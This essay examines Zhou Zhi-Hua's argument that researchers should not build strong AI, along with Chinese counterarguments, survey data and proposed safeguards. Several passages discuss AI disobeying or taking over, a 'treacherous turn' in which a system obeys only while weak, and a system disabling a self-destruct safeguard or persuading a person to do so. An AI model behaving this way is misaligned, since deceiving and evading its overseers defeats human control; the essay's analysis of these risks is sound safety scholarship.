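# Zhou Zhi-Hua's argument that AI researchers should not pursue strong AI

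## Who is Zhou Zhi-Hua, and what does "strong AI" mean?

Zhou Zhi-Hua (周志华, born 1973) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn rules from data. He is a professor and vice president at Nanjing University. Around 2018, Zhou argued in Chinese venues that mainstream AI research does not aim at "strong AI", and that nobody should build it, even if it proves feasible, because of the danger to humans.

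"Strong AI" commonly means either a machine with a mind or a machine that can do whatever people can do, whether or not it has a mind. Zhou's argument reads quite differently under each meaning.

### Zhou's work

Zhou took all three of his degrees at Nanjing University, joined its computer science department in 2001 and founded LAMDA, its institute for machine learning and data mining, in 2004, according to the curriculum vitae on his university page. He told Gan Xiao (甘晓) (2026), in *为人工智能打造应对现实世界复杂变化的理论方法体系*, a report for *China Science Daily*, that in the 1990s his field was the coldest of cold topics and some people called AI a fraud.

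Zhou became known for his work on ensemble learning, which means training several models for one task and combining their answers, for instance by majority vote. This helps when the models make different mistakes. If three classifiers are each wrong on 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, two or more are wrong on the same case only 2.8% of the time. In practice, models' errors overlap, so much of the work is in making the models differ without making them less accurate. Zhou has also worked on learning from partly labelled data. A hospital may have a hundred thousand scans but a doctor's diagnosis for only a thousand. The other scans still show how the cases cluster, and an algorithm can use the gaps between clusters as boundaries between diagnoses.

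Since about 2012 the group has also worked on what Zhou calls open-environment machine learning. Conventional training assumes that the set of possible answers is fixed, that the inputs always have the same features, that later data resemble the training data, and that the objective never changes. *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) drops these assumptions and uses a forest disease monitor as its running example. An insect pest new to the region brings a disease the model has no label for. Sensor batteries die and foresters install new sensors, so the input features change. A model trained on summer signals has to work in winter.

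For the new disease, Zhou wants the model to flag an unfamiliar case, a human user to name the new class, and the model to learn it from a few examples without retraining on all its earlier data. The hard part is telling a new disease from an unusual case of a known one. Zhou concedes that this is sometimes impossible, and the usual methods assume that cases of a new class look more unusual than outliers from known classes. For the dying sensors, one remedy is to train a second model in advance on data from only the sensors that will survive, penalizing it when its predictions differ from the full model's. The second model takes over when the other sensors stop working.

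Zhou chaired the China Computer Federation's AI committee from 2012 to 2019. In 2023 he became president of the trustees of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which runs one of the field's main conferences. The South China Morning Post's *Scientist from Nanjing University takes up top role at international AI organisation* (2023) reported that he was the first president from a mainland Chinese institution in more than fifty years. His term ran to 2025, and he stays on the board as past president until 2027, according to IJCAI's *Current Trustees*.

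Zhou was helping to run the field's conferences around 2018, so he is about as good a witness as one could find on what AI researchers were working on then. A cynic might add that his testimony is convenient, because the public has no reason to fear respectable researchers if they work only on weak AI. His authority also does not cover the whole argument. Whether a self-conscious machine would turn against its makers is not a question in machine learning, so his fellowships do not settle it.

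### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the distinction between weak and strong AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets psychologists state and test their hypotheses more rigorously. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program "really is a mind" that literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. Both are claims that one can believe or deny, so strong AI in this original sense is not a kind of machine that anyone could build or decline to build.

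Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. His target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate it, but a human reader would infer that he did not, and Schank's program could do the same. To test whether this amounts to understanding, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he could not read, and an English rulebook for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese.

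Many AI researchers replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, does understand Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that a second system, running inside him without his knowledge, would understand Chinese, but Searle thought this assumed what it had to prove. Zhou's argument relies only on the more modest point that how a machine behaves and whether it has a mind are separate questions.

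Later writers turned "strong AI" into a name for a kind of machine, and many of them dropped the mind from the definition. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, a report on a survey in China, defined it purely by ability. Narrow AI handles specific tasks and cannot extend itself to others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do everything that humans can. Superintelligence surpasses humans in every aspect of intelligence. Strong AI, in their scheme, covers AGI and superintelligence together. (Other definitions of AGI ask a little less, a match for humans across most cognitive tasks, but they too are about ability.)

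Suppose a company sells a program that does every office job, from negotiating contracts to managing staff, at least as well as people do, but has no experiences or sense of self. This program is strong AI by the ability standard, or close to it, since only physical work is missing, but it is weak AI by the mind standard. A researcher who had promised never to build a conscious machine could therefore build it without breaking that promise.

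Chinese usage shifts between the two senses. The term 强人工智能 literally means "strong artificial intelligence", but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, a paper on technical responses to its risks, translate it as "artificial general intelligence" in their English title. Their risk analysis still brings in the idea of a mind, because it lists uncontrollable autonomous consciousness among the three sources of danger. In the survey, Zeng and Sun defined strong AI by ability, but some respondents doubted that it could be achieved because, they said, consciousness and emotion are the key to it and machines cannot have them.

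Zhou has not used the term consistently either. In Nanjing University's *Artificial Intelligence*, the English version of a profile that the *People's Daily* ran in November 2017, Zhou uses "strong AI" in the ability sense, treating "artificial general intelligence or strong AI" as a single thing, the attempt to make robots as smart as humans or smarter. Zhou says there that scientists mainly study weak or narrow AI, which imitates certain human abilities to help people in daily life.

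By 2022 the emphasis had moved to the mind. *Inspired, but not mimicking* (Zhao, 2022) records a *National Science Review* panel in which Zhou saw no need to create "intelligent organisms that have self-consciousness, that may disobey" or even displace human beings. When the psychologist Fu Xiaolan suggested that a machine living among people might need self-consciousness, Zhou answered that programs can already exhibit emotions but that it is hard to say they have any, a position consistent with Searle's view. Another panellist, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu, said "I agree" to Zhou's first remark and then rejected a general AI that would reproduce human intelligence as a whole. Tan's point was about ability, so the two may not have been agreeing about the same thing.

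Zhou's warning concerns strong AI in the mind sense, since in 2022 he connected self-consciousness with disobedience. For Zhou, weak AI is then everything that behaves intelligently and remains a tool. This is broader than Searle's weak AI, which was a tool for psychologists. Zhou's favourite comparison is with flight. Birds inspired people to build aircraft, but aircraft fly by other means, and nobody demands that they fly as birds do.

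The choice of definition even affects whether work in Zhou's own laboratory counts as progress towards strong AI. Zeng and Sun base their definition of AGI on the capacity to adapt to challenges from the environment. A forest monitor that copes with unforeseen diseases is a small step towards strong AI under that definition, but just a better instrument under the mind definition.

### China between 2015 and 2018

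In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long post about the road to superintelligence. By February a Chinese translation was spreading on WeChat, China's main messaging app, with a title presenting it as the strongest case yet for the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and upend society. William Wang (王威廉) (2015) responded to the post that June with *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory") in *Communications of the CCF* (CCCF), the magazine of the China Computer Federation.

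Wang, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, called the theory junk science. Wang argued that it had no rigorous mathematical statement, proof, testable measure or repeatable experiment behind it, that mainstream AI research had never accepted it, and that nobody was doing scientific work on it. A good part of the essay attacks the futurist Ray Kurzweil, including the longevity supplements he sold, which has no bearing on whether machines can surpass people.

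Wang thought it was "completely unnecessary" to fear for human safety, because speech recognition struggled with strong accents, machine translation from Chinese into English was disappointing, and deep learning had brought no breakthrough in reasoning, planning or robotics. This was a fair description of AI in 2015, and it supports the conclusion that dangerous machines were not imminent. It doesn't show that they would never come, or settle whether anyone should try to build them, which is the question Zhou's 2018 essay addresses. Wang used "strong AI" in the ability sense, to mean the stage at which a machine's IQ passes ours.

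The mood changed nine months later, in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game with a very long history in China. Ding (2018) reports in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, that two professors who advised on the government's AI plan called the win a "Sputnik moment". In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie three games to none. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan that aimed to raise the core AI industry's yearly output to one trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030.

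By then the public argument was more about human standing than about industry. At a forum that the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (*Wenhui Bao*) printed as *人工智能* (2017), the humanities scholar Yu Hai said that Ke Jie's defeat had made many people worry about human dignity. An engineer asked Yu about a talk in Beijing that month by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had predicted that inorganic beings would gradually bring the organic human species to an end. Yu replied, in the next day's 文汇报 (2017), that Harari was right that machines so far have intelligence without consciousness, but that his prediction therefore fails because it assumes conscious inorganic beings. Yu's reply implies that consciousness is what would make a capable machine a rival to humans. Zhou's remark about self-conscious organisms makes the same link, less categorically. One might doubt that link because a system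 like the office program could do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen target without any awareness of itself.

There was little specialist discussion of AI safety in China. Ding counted more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI in California, a founding event for the field, and only one worked at a Chinese institution at the time. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had funded 37 safety researchers, none at a Chinese institution. Of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its open letter against autonomous weapons, three were based at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. But these figures only measure participation in Western initiatives, so they exclude debates in Chinese, like the one in Shanghai.

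Ding did find the beginnings of a discussion. In its plan, the State Council promised initial laws, ethical norms and some capacity for assessing AI security by 2025, and a fuller system by 2030, but gave no further specifics. In November 2017 the research institute of the technology company Tencent published a book, written with academics from a government-affiliated think tank, that discussed the Asilomar conference's principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At a seminar to launch it, Shen Weixing, dean of Tsinghua University's law school, said AI's development was a trend to embrace without worrying too much, while Li Guobin, head of a Beijing institute for communication law, wanted scholars to tackle the legal problems before they arose. In Ding's account, neither asked whether there was a kind of AI that researchers should not build.

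## What did Zhou argue, and does the reasoning hold?

Zhou's starkest warning about strong AI comes from a secondhand source. The slides for a January 2019 conference talk, *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019), quote Zhou as saying that the day strong AI emerges will probably be the day humanity faces its greatest survival crisis. Zhou adds that serious researchers who really believe their efforts will produce results "should not touch strong AI".

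Tse does not give a source for the quotation on the slide. It may come from Zhou's 2018 essay, but it does not show whether Zhou also argued there that nobody knows a technical path to strong AI, or whose work he cited. The account below therefore relies on Tse's quotation, the 2017 *People's Daily* profile and the 2022 *National Science Review* panel, not the essay itself.

1. Mainstream AI researchers aim to make tools that help people. They do not aim at strong AI.
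2. People do not need strong AI, because tools are enough.
3. A strong AI would be conscious of itself, and might disobey humans or take their place.
4. Its arrival would therefore probably be the greatest crisis of survival that humanity has faced.
5. So researchers should not try to build it, even if they could.

Steps 1 to 3 follow Zhou's remarks in 2017 and 2022, and steps 4 and 5 follow Tse's quotation. The order of the steps and the "therefore" are a reconstruction.

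The case for abstaining doesn't depend on step 1. If strong AI is as dangerous as Zhou claims in step 4, researchers should not pursue it, whether or not most of them are doing so now. Zhou uses step 1 mainly to reassure people. When the psychologist Fu Xiaolan said on the panel that some users fear stronger machines will harm people, Zhou answered that most AI researchers only want to make helpful tools, and that they should explain this better to the public.

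Step 3 has a gap, because being self-aware is not the same as wanting something. A machine has no reason to disobey its owner unless it wants something the owner does not, so the argument needs strong AI to have interests of its own. Fu came close to this point earlier in the discussion, according to Zhao's record, by saying that humans and animals need intelligence to stay alive, while computers have no desire to survive and just follow instructions. On that view, a desire to survive would be more worrying than self-consciousness. Zhou may have assumed that the two come together, as they do in people, but a machine could perhaps have one without the other.

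Tse's quotation also includes the condition that researchers believe their efforts will produce results. Zhou seems to be arguing that researchers are not serious if they don't expect to succeed and reckless if they do. But a lot of research falls in between. Suppose that 100 independent groups each put their own chance of building strong AI at 2%. Each group would expect to fail, but if these estimates are right, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A rule against pursuing strong AI would therefore have to cover projects that are unlikely to succeed as well.

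### Birds and aircraft

Zhou's case for step 2 relies on his comparison between AI and flight. In Nanjing University's version of the 2017 profile, he asks whether aeroplanes fly "better" than birds, and says it is hard to tell. Aeroplanes go higher and farther, but they are less agile and cannot reproduce. They do what people wanted from flight, and people do not mind that they lack birds' other abilities.

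In Zhou's view, neuroscience can suggest what to attempt, while mathematics and engineering usually have to supply the method. Some experience supports this. Zhou told the panel that almost all deep neural networks are still based on a model of the neuron from 1943. But researchers had spent half a century trying to copy the way real neurons fire in timed pulses, with very limited success. If so, an engineer who wants a better tool has little reason to copy the brain in detail, and so little reason to copy whatever makes it conscious.

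But an aircraft still needs lift, even though it doesn't need feathers, and a very capable machine might need consciousness in the same way. On the panel, He Sheng, who studies vision and the brain, similarly asked whether consciousness has a function or is a mere by-product of brain activity. He suggested listing which mental functions depend on it and which don't. If long-range planning turned out to depend on consciousness, anyone who built a good enough planner would have built a conscious machine, whatever their motives.

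The comparison also does not limit what tools can do. Aircraft overtook birds in speed and range without copying them closely, and AI could overtake people in the same way. The remark about little aeroplanes may be more reassuring, since a machine that cannot reproduce is unlikely to take over the planet, but software is much easier to copy than an aeroplane.

### The other panellists

Lin Huimin, a computer scientist who chaired the panel, asked whether AI needs consciousness and emotion. Zhou answered with his remark about self-conscious organisms, starting from the premise that computer scientists want "intelligent tools that obey and help humans".

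Tan Tieniu agreed, calling a general AI modelled on humans "neither possible nor necessary" and saying it should not be a major direction for research. That is advice about priorities. Nobody has to forbid such a machine if it is impossible, and people may still build it if it is merely unnecessary. Tan had sounded keener earlier, calling the leap from narrow to general AI an "inevitable trend" in Tse's slides from 2019. The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because Tan still told the 2022 panel that it is good to use one system for several tasks.

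Fu questioned whether tools are enough, because a machine that cooperates with people as a counterpart has to recognise their feelings and respond suitably. Fu thought this might require self-consciousness. Zhou distinguished exhibiting emotions from having them, drawing on affective computing, a branch of AI that makes people feel they are dealing with an emotional agent. Lin agreed with Zhou, saying that a program can deceive people into thinking a computer has emotions when it has none.

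Zhou's answer is good if the machine only has to behave suitably. A care robot that notices distress and fetches a nurse has done its job whether or not it feels anything. But some people want a companion who cares about them, and a convincing imitation does not give them that, even if they never find out. Zhou would have to say that they can do without that care or look for it in other people.

Gu Yong, a neuroscientist, thought consciousness too poorly defined to discuss as a whole, and picked out parts that AI probably needs. A self-driving car, for example, has to work out what other drivers intend. Gu also described a robotic arm, built by a group at Columbia University, that made random movements until it had learned a model of its own body. It could then pick up balls and drop them in a cup without feedback, and when the researchers altered the arm, it learned a new model. Gu compared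 this to a baby discovering its arms. The arm has self-awareness of a sort, which is useful, but nobody expects the arm to rebel. If self-consciousness comes in degrees, Zhou needs to say at what degree the danger begins.

Two of the panellists saw the danger in how people use AI. Liu Zhuojun, a mathematician, would not let algorithms make fundamental decisions such as whether to launch a missile. This would limit how AI is used without ruling out any kind of machine. Tan said that whether AI is a devil or an angel depends on whether its user is one. That is roughly true of tools, but Zhou fears a machine that no longer has a user in that sense.

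When Gu complained that chatbots pick up offensive language from their training data, Zhou conceded that there is too much text for people to screen in advance. A system with no interests of its own can evidently still behave in ways its makers did not want, which bears on whether an AI needs a mind to be dangerous.

### From "not needed" to "not allowed"

Step 2 cannot support a prohibition by itself, because people do plenty of things they do not need to do, but it does affect how much risk is acceptable. Let B be the extra benefit of strong AI over what good tools would provide anyway, L the loss if it turns on humanity, and p the probability that it does. If one simply weighs expected gains against expected losses, building strong AI is worthwhile only if (1 − p)B is greater than pL. If B is zero, no risk is worth taking, so Zhou does not have to estimate p. If B is large, he has to estimate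 p, which nobody knows how to measure. For example, if L is a thousand times B, building strong AI is worthwhile whenever p is below about 0.1%.

Zeng and Sun's survey gives some evidence about whether B is close to zero. Of the 1,032 people who took part in 2021, 77.13% said that strong AI should be developed, although 68.41% thought that it posed an existential risk. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. The researchers recruited partly through WeChat, and largely among students and scholars connected with AI, so the figures do not measure Chinese opinion in general. But many respondents who took the danger seriously still thought the benefits worth pursuing.

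But the survey defined strong AI by what it can do, and tools could provide most of the benefits that respondents named. They hoped for higher productivity, less work, protection from natural disasters and exploration of the universe. Zhou could reply that none of this requires a machine with a mind. (This reply and those below are reconstructions.) A few respondents similarly said that people could get the benefits of strong AI by other means.

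This is the strongest part of Zhou's position, though it makes the prohibition narrower than it sounds. If only machines with minds are off limits, researchers can still build mindless ones that do everything people can do. Building a conscious machine might also teach us more about how consciousness arises than any amount of brain scanning, a benefit that mindless tools could not fully replace. Zhou could say that this knowledge is not worth risking everyone's survival, and most people would probably agree, but B is then small rather than zero.

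### Could strong AI arrive anyway?

Step 1 is not enough to support Zhou's reassurance to the public, which also requires that the minority who do aim at strong AI don't build it and that nobody builds it by accident.

In 2019, a minority in the field already hoped to build strong AI, at least in the ability sense of the term. Tse quotes Yao Xing, a vice president of Tencent, saying that building AGI was one of three strategic directions for the company's AI lab. Horizon Robotics had a chief scientist for general AI. Zhou Bowen, who directed AI research at the retailer JD.com, counted seven major technical challenges between narrow and general AI. Their projects were more modest than their ambitions, though. The Tencent systems that Tse lists played Go, StarCraft II and a popular battle game. Zhou Zhi-Hua was roughly right about what most researchers were doing.

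Fewer people set out to build a machine with a mind, but some do. In *Theory of Cognitive Relativity*, Li (2024) argues that the core of strong AI is consciousness, not power. Li proposes a principle about the physical conditions under which matter produces consciousness, derives from it that a being's capacity for consciousness cannot exceed its capacity for sensation, and suggests a new approach to making machines conscious. The theory may well be wrong, but it is a published plan for doing what Zhou says nobody should do.

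Zhou needs the premise that weak AI will not become strong AI by accident. Bin Liu of Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou has defended it in *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"* (2021), which treats the two as distinct research paradigms and asks what weak AI is worth if it has no chance of becoming strong AI. But Liu uses "strong AI" to mean AGI, so the paper's March 2021 forecast is about ability and is not much evidence about whether machines will come to have minds.

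On the panel, Lin made the bolder claim that computers have been proved unable to generate programs automatically from arbitrary requirements, and concluded that only humans can write programs and that computers cannot extend their own capabilities. The conclusion does not follow, because a machine that cannot satisfy every possible requirement may still satisfy a great many. Human programmers cannot satisfy every requirement either. Language models now write working programs from requests in plain English.

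Zhou could reply, using his own comparison, that nobody ever got a bird by improving an aeroplane, and that anyone who thinks a tool will become conscious should explain how. That seems fair, but Zhou also told the panel that it is hard to judge whether machines really have intelligence or emotions, or only exhibit them. If so, it would be just as hard to judge whether a tool had become conscious, and a laboratory could build a conscious machine without noticing.

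Zhou could answer that the rule governs what researchers try to do, not what their machines turn out to be. Intentions are easier to check than consciousness, and a funding agency can reject a proposal that states strong AI as its goal. This makes the rule workable, but it does not prevent researchers from creating strong AI by accident.

### Safeguards and rivals

Some researchers would rather make strong AI safe than give it up. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), Liu, Zhang and colleagues recommend making its workings interpretable, strictly limiting its basic values, selecting its motives and giving it human values. A February 2026 commentary in China Daily similarly asked developers of superintelligence to put safety first and build it into the system's "genes".

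Zhou's best reply is probably that nobody can fully test a safeguard against a mind that may want to get around it until that mind exists. Engineers learn to make bridges and aircraft safe partly by studying the ones that fail, but if the safeguard's first failure is the survival crisis, nobody could learn from it and try again. He could add that a machine whose makers can permanently fix its motives is still a tool, so it isn't the strong AI he warned about.

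The point about testing matters only if the machine is powerful. A self-conscious program as intelligent as a mouse, running on a laptop with no network connection, could disobey without endangering anyone. Step 4 therefore does not follow from step 3 alone. Strong AI threatens human survival only if it is both self-conscious and highly capable. In 2017 Zhou described strong AI research as the attempt to make robots as smart as people or smarter, and in 2022 he warned about self-consciousness. If the danger requires both, researchers might begin with weak conscious machines and learn from them how such minds behave. Zhou could object that the same research would teach people to build stronger ones, and that doing so might take only more computers. But that objection is about where the research leads, and he would have to show that nobody could stop before building a dangerous machine.

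Self-consciousness does not imply hostility, either. Employees are conscious and sometimes disobey, but very few try to take over the firm. Zhou only says that strong AI "may" disobey, which is hard to deny. According to the quotation in Tse's slides, this makes a survival crisis probable, but neither the quotation nor the panel discussion contains an argument for that.

Another problem is that some people will not abstain. Tse's talk opened with a warning that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. In an ordinary arms race, a country that holds back ends up unarmed against an armed rival. If strong AI is coming regardless, careful researchers who refuse to work on it may leave its development to careless ones.

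Zhou has a reasonable answer to this. A machine that may disobey its makers does not give them a weapon. If a rival country builds one, everyone is in danger, and building a second at home adds to the danger. Each country is therefore better off not building one, whatever the other does, and has no reason to race. But this works only if both sides believe step 3. A government that expects its machine to obey will see a weapon worth having. The builder most confident of control is likely to go first, and is also the one most likely to have overestimated that control.

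Agreements between governments might help. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, argues that the two countries share a strong interest in AI safety despite their intensifying competition, and proposes joint risk assessment, more academic collaboration and coordination against malicious users of AI. Zhou's appeal, as Tse quotes it, is to individual researchers and includes no means of stopping those who ignore it. He could reply that refusal would still have some effect, because a project of this size would need many skilled people and a widely shared norm would make them harder to hire. The size of that effect would depend on how many of Zhou's colleagues accepted the norm.

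## What have other Chinese researchers said about building strong AI?

Liu and colleagues open their 2021 paper on the risks of AGI with four views from Chinese researchers. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University thought that existing methods were flawed and that true AI was still very far off. The mathematician Xu Zongben expected it to take several decades. They also cite Zhou's essay in the January 2018 issue of CCCF, 关于强人工智能 ("On Strong AI"). In their summary, Zhou argued that recent progress comes from narrow AI, that mainstream academics do not treat AGI as a direction for research, and that researchers should not actively pursue it "owing to various concerns". The summary fits Zhou's later remarks, though it does not specify the concerns. Huang Tiejun's view, the fourth, is close to the opposite of Zhou's.

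### Huang Tiejun's reply

Huang is a computer scientist at Peking University who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory founded in 2018. His essay 也谈强人工智能 (roughly "More on Strong AI") appeared in CCCF in February 2018, one issue after Zhou's. Chinese writers use titles like this to join a discussion someone else started, so the essay is almost certainly a direct reply to Zhou.

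Huang argued that people cannot remain satisfied with weak AI, that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence, and that science has yet to solve ultimate problems such as the mystery of consciousness. This summary also comes from Liu and colleagues, but it is presumably fair to Huang, who is one of the paper's seven authors.

The point about consciousness is the strongest objection to Zhou's claim that tools are enough. The claim that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence is weaker. If it is true, abstaining is futile, but that doesn't make strong AI worth building.

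Huang also disagrees with Zhou about whether engineers should copy the brain. In 2017 Huang proposed pursuing AGI by imitating the brain with a "neurocomputer", which carries signals as pulses like those of real neurons. He had already argued in a 2015 newspaper article that there was no fundamental barrier to a machine matching or surpassing the brain, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three of China's leading researchers. Huang hoped such a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but added that it "remains to be seen" whether it would be an angel or a devil.

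A close enough copy of the brain might also reproduce whatever makes people conscious, and perhaps their desire to survive. Zhou's warning therefore applies more directly to Huang's programme than to most AI research.

### Safeguards in place of abstention

The 2021 paper, whose authors also include Gao Wen, addresses Zhou's question but not his argument. It cites his essay once, in the list of views, and then discusses how to make AGI safe. Gao and his co-authors have an idea of AGI close to Zhou's strong AI, since they say that the concept emphasises consciousness and they describe a possible "machine with a soul".

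Liu and colleagues trace the danger to three sources. One is that people cannot explain what the models do. If a machine diagnoses a patient and nobody knows which factors it weighed, doctors can judge it only by its record. A second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. A European rocket failed because its data had more digits than the hardware could handle, and a wrong assumption led to a pricing error on Wall Street that cost over a trillion dollars. Neither the rocket nor the trading software was conscious, so promising never to build conscious machines would not remove either danger.

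The remaining source is autonomous consciousness. The authors think people can control the first version of an AGI well, but that it could then design its own rules of development, improve itself repeatedly and become impossible for humans to understand. They do not show that this requires consciousness, and a program with no experiences might rewrite its own code just as effectively.

They also concede that an AGI might obey while it is weak and stop once it is strong, which supports Zhou's argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this change the "treacherous turn". If an AGI could do this, its good behaviour in early tests would be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

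Some of their safeguards therefore don't depend on the machine's good intentions. Fixed rules would limit the actions it can take, and a separate monitor would follow its behaviour over time and interrupt anything contrary to human values. Others try to give it the right motives, using four methods from Bostrom:

- write its rules or goals directly;
- limit its ambitions;
- start with a system whose motives are acceptable and make it more intelligent;
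- specify a procedure by which it works out its own standards.

The authors acknowledge that a machine with the goal of making people smile might stimulate their muscles instead of making them happy, and that acceptable motives might not survive a large increase in intelligence. They call evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidates at random and keep the best, a feasible way to instil human values, but then say that reproducing values that took millions of years to evolve would be extremely hard, and possible only by simulating a whole brain. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticises this reversal and the authors' inconsistent use of "consciousness", which in one place means a capacity for learning that researchers should develop and in another means what lets a machine escape control.

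The authors say in their conclusion that AGI should serve people only passively and should not learn on its own initiative. Zhou would call such a machine a tool. It also seems unlikely to reveal the secret of consciousness, and finding that secret was one of Huang's reasons for wanting strong AI.

### Huang on coexistence

In 2023 Huang signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that by mid-2025 he preferred speeding up work on defences to slowing development. Huang said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness. He has also called for as much investment in managing the risks as in development, though he doubted that it would happen. BAAI has not produced much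 safety research.

The backdrop at BAAI's June 2026 conference read "100 relationships between humans and AI". 任 (2026) reported in *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系* that Huang described the relationship as that of parents and children. Children disobey their parents and eventually take their place, which is what Zhou feared from strong AI. Most parents accept this because they expect their children to keep caring about them, so the comparison is reassuring only if there is reason to expect the same of a machine.

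智东西 interviewed Huang at the conference (*70分钟深度对话黄铁军*, 2026). According to the reporter's summary, Huang thinks AI has not developed consciousness in the narrow human sense but already responds in ways that resemble conscious behaviour. He called AI that improves itself "feasible but uncontrollable", though he did not want to exaggerate the danger. He suggested that AI and humans might coexist rationally, since AI needs electricity and humans need food.

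Huang favours building strong AI, so his use of "uncontrollable" is striking. Elsewhere in the interview he is much more confident about robots. He told 智东西 that their makers will never let them act as they please, and can monitor and correct every step because a robot's perceptions and intentions are completely transparent. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, which put models that nobody can explain first among its dangers. Perhaps Huang was describing robots that people still supervise, and kept "uncontrollable" for systems that rewrite themselves. If so, his own safeguards would not contain those systems, and Zhou would say that nobody should build them.

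The remark about food and electricity is not very comforting either. People also need electricity, and solar panels can compete with crops for land.

### Zhao Tingyang's conditions

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes competition for energy seriously. In *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, Ding summarises a long essay in which Zhao treats superintelligence as an existential risk. Tse quotes him as saying that superintelligence may still be some time away, but that people have reason to prepare because AI could bring the "irreversible end of humanity". Ding compares him with Bostrom and does not connect the essay with Zhou, so it is safest to read it as a separate answer to the same question.

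The first of Zhao Tingyang's baseline conditions for safety is practically unlimited energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and a superintelligence would not have to compete for it. This would remove one motive for conflict, but a superintelligence might still resist people who tried to switch it off or change its goals.

A second condition is a kind of bomb inside the AI that destroys it if it tries to modify its own programming. The designers would have to decide what counts as modification. Zhou's forest monitor has to change itself whenever it learns to recognise a new disease, so a bomb that went off each time would make it useless. If the bomb ignored ordinary learning, a clever system might use that learning to get round the restriction. It might also disable the bomb first, or persuade a person to do so.

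Zhao Tingyang's last condition is a world order modeled on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea that he has developed into a theory of world politics in which no country is an outsider. Governments that did not fear each other would have less reason to race to build strong AI, but such an order would probably be harder to achieve than a treaty against building it.

If these really are conditions, nobody should build a superintelligence until all of them hold, and at present none does. In practice this is close to Zhou's advice, but Zhou's quoted warning has no time limit, while Zhao Tingyang's conditions would eventually allow superintelligence. Zhao's conditions also apply to any sufficiently capable machine, whether or not it has a mind.

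### A survey of 1,032 people

Zeng and Sun ran a questionnaire from 18 May to 14 July 2021 on strong AI in the ability sense, not on Zhou's essay. Of the valid respondents, about 14% were AI scholars, 15% worked in AI development, 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% from the humanities and social sciences, and 38% from other occupations. Huang took part in the early discussions and helped to reach the professional organisations through which the researchers invited 63 leading experts.

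| Question | All respondents | Leading experts |
|---|---|---|
| Can strong AI be achieved? | Most said yes | 80.65% |
| Should it be developed? | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Does it pose an existential risk? | 68.41% | 72.13% |

More than 76% of the respondents who worked in AI thought that strong AI could be achieved. The most common answer for when it would arrive was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun also report that 89.08% chose either "after 2120" or an earlier date. Because "after 2120" has no end, this figure shows only that about one person in nine gave no date.

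The experts' answers are the most relevant to Zhou's argument because he appeals to serious researchers. At least half of them must have said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that people should develop it. Their reasons for fear included a machine's self-awareness, its unpredictability and competition with people for resources. They evidently knew about the dangers that worried Zhou.

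The two answers are compatible. Respondents were not asked how large the risk was, so a person who put the chance of extinction at 1% and one who put it at 60% could both say yes, and the first might think the benefits worth the risk. Most respondents also expected strong AI to be decades away, which would leave time to work on safeguards, and about 69% thought it could coexist harmoniously with humans. Those who said strong AI should be developed may have meant once it is safe, since respondents generally said that people need to solve the ethical problems.

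None of this refutes Zhou's argument. Zeng and Sun are right that preventing strong AI would go against the majority view in the survey, but a majority can misjudge a risk. The result does show that, since many researchers already agree the catastrophe is possible, an appeal like Zhou's has to change their minds about how probable or how avoidable it is.

The sample does not support much more than that. People chose whether to take part, and those keen on AI may have been more likely to answer, so the 77% figure could be off by more than the roughly three percentage points expected for a random sample of Chinese researchers. Fewer than 300 of the respondents worked in AI. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least favourable to development, at 63.64%, but that is only about 35 of roughly 55 people.

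The survey's anonymity is a strength, because prominent people in China generally avoid public statements that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, as *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out. But respondents answered more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and many might answer differently now.

### Will tools stay tools?

Bin Liu, who does not cite Zhou, thinks weak AI will probably never become strong AI. If he is right, there may be little for a ban on strong AI to prevent. He also calls strong AI "AGI", but he takes his definitions from Searle, so his forecast is about whether machines will have minds as well as what they will be able to do.

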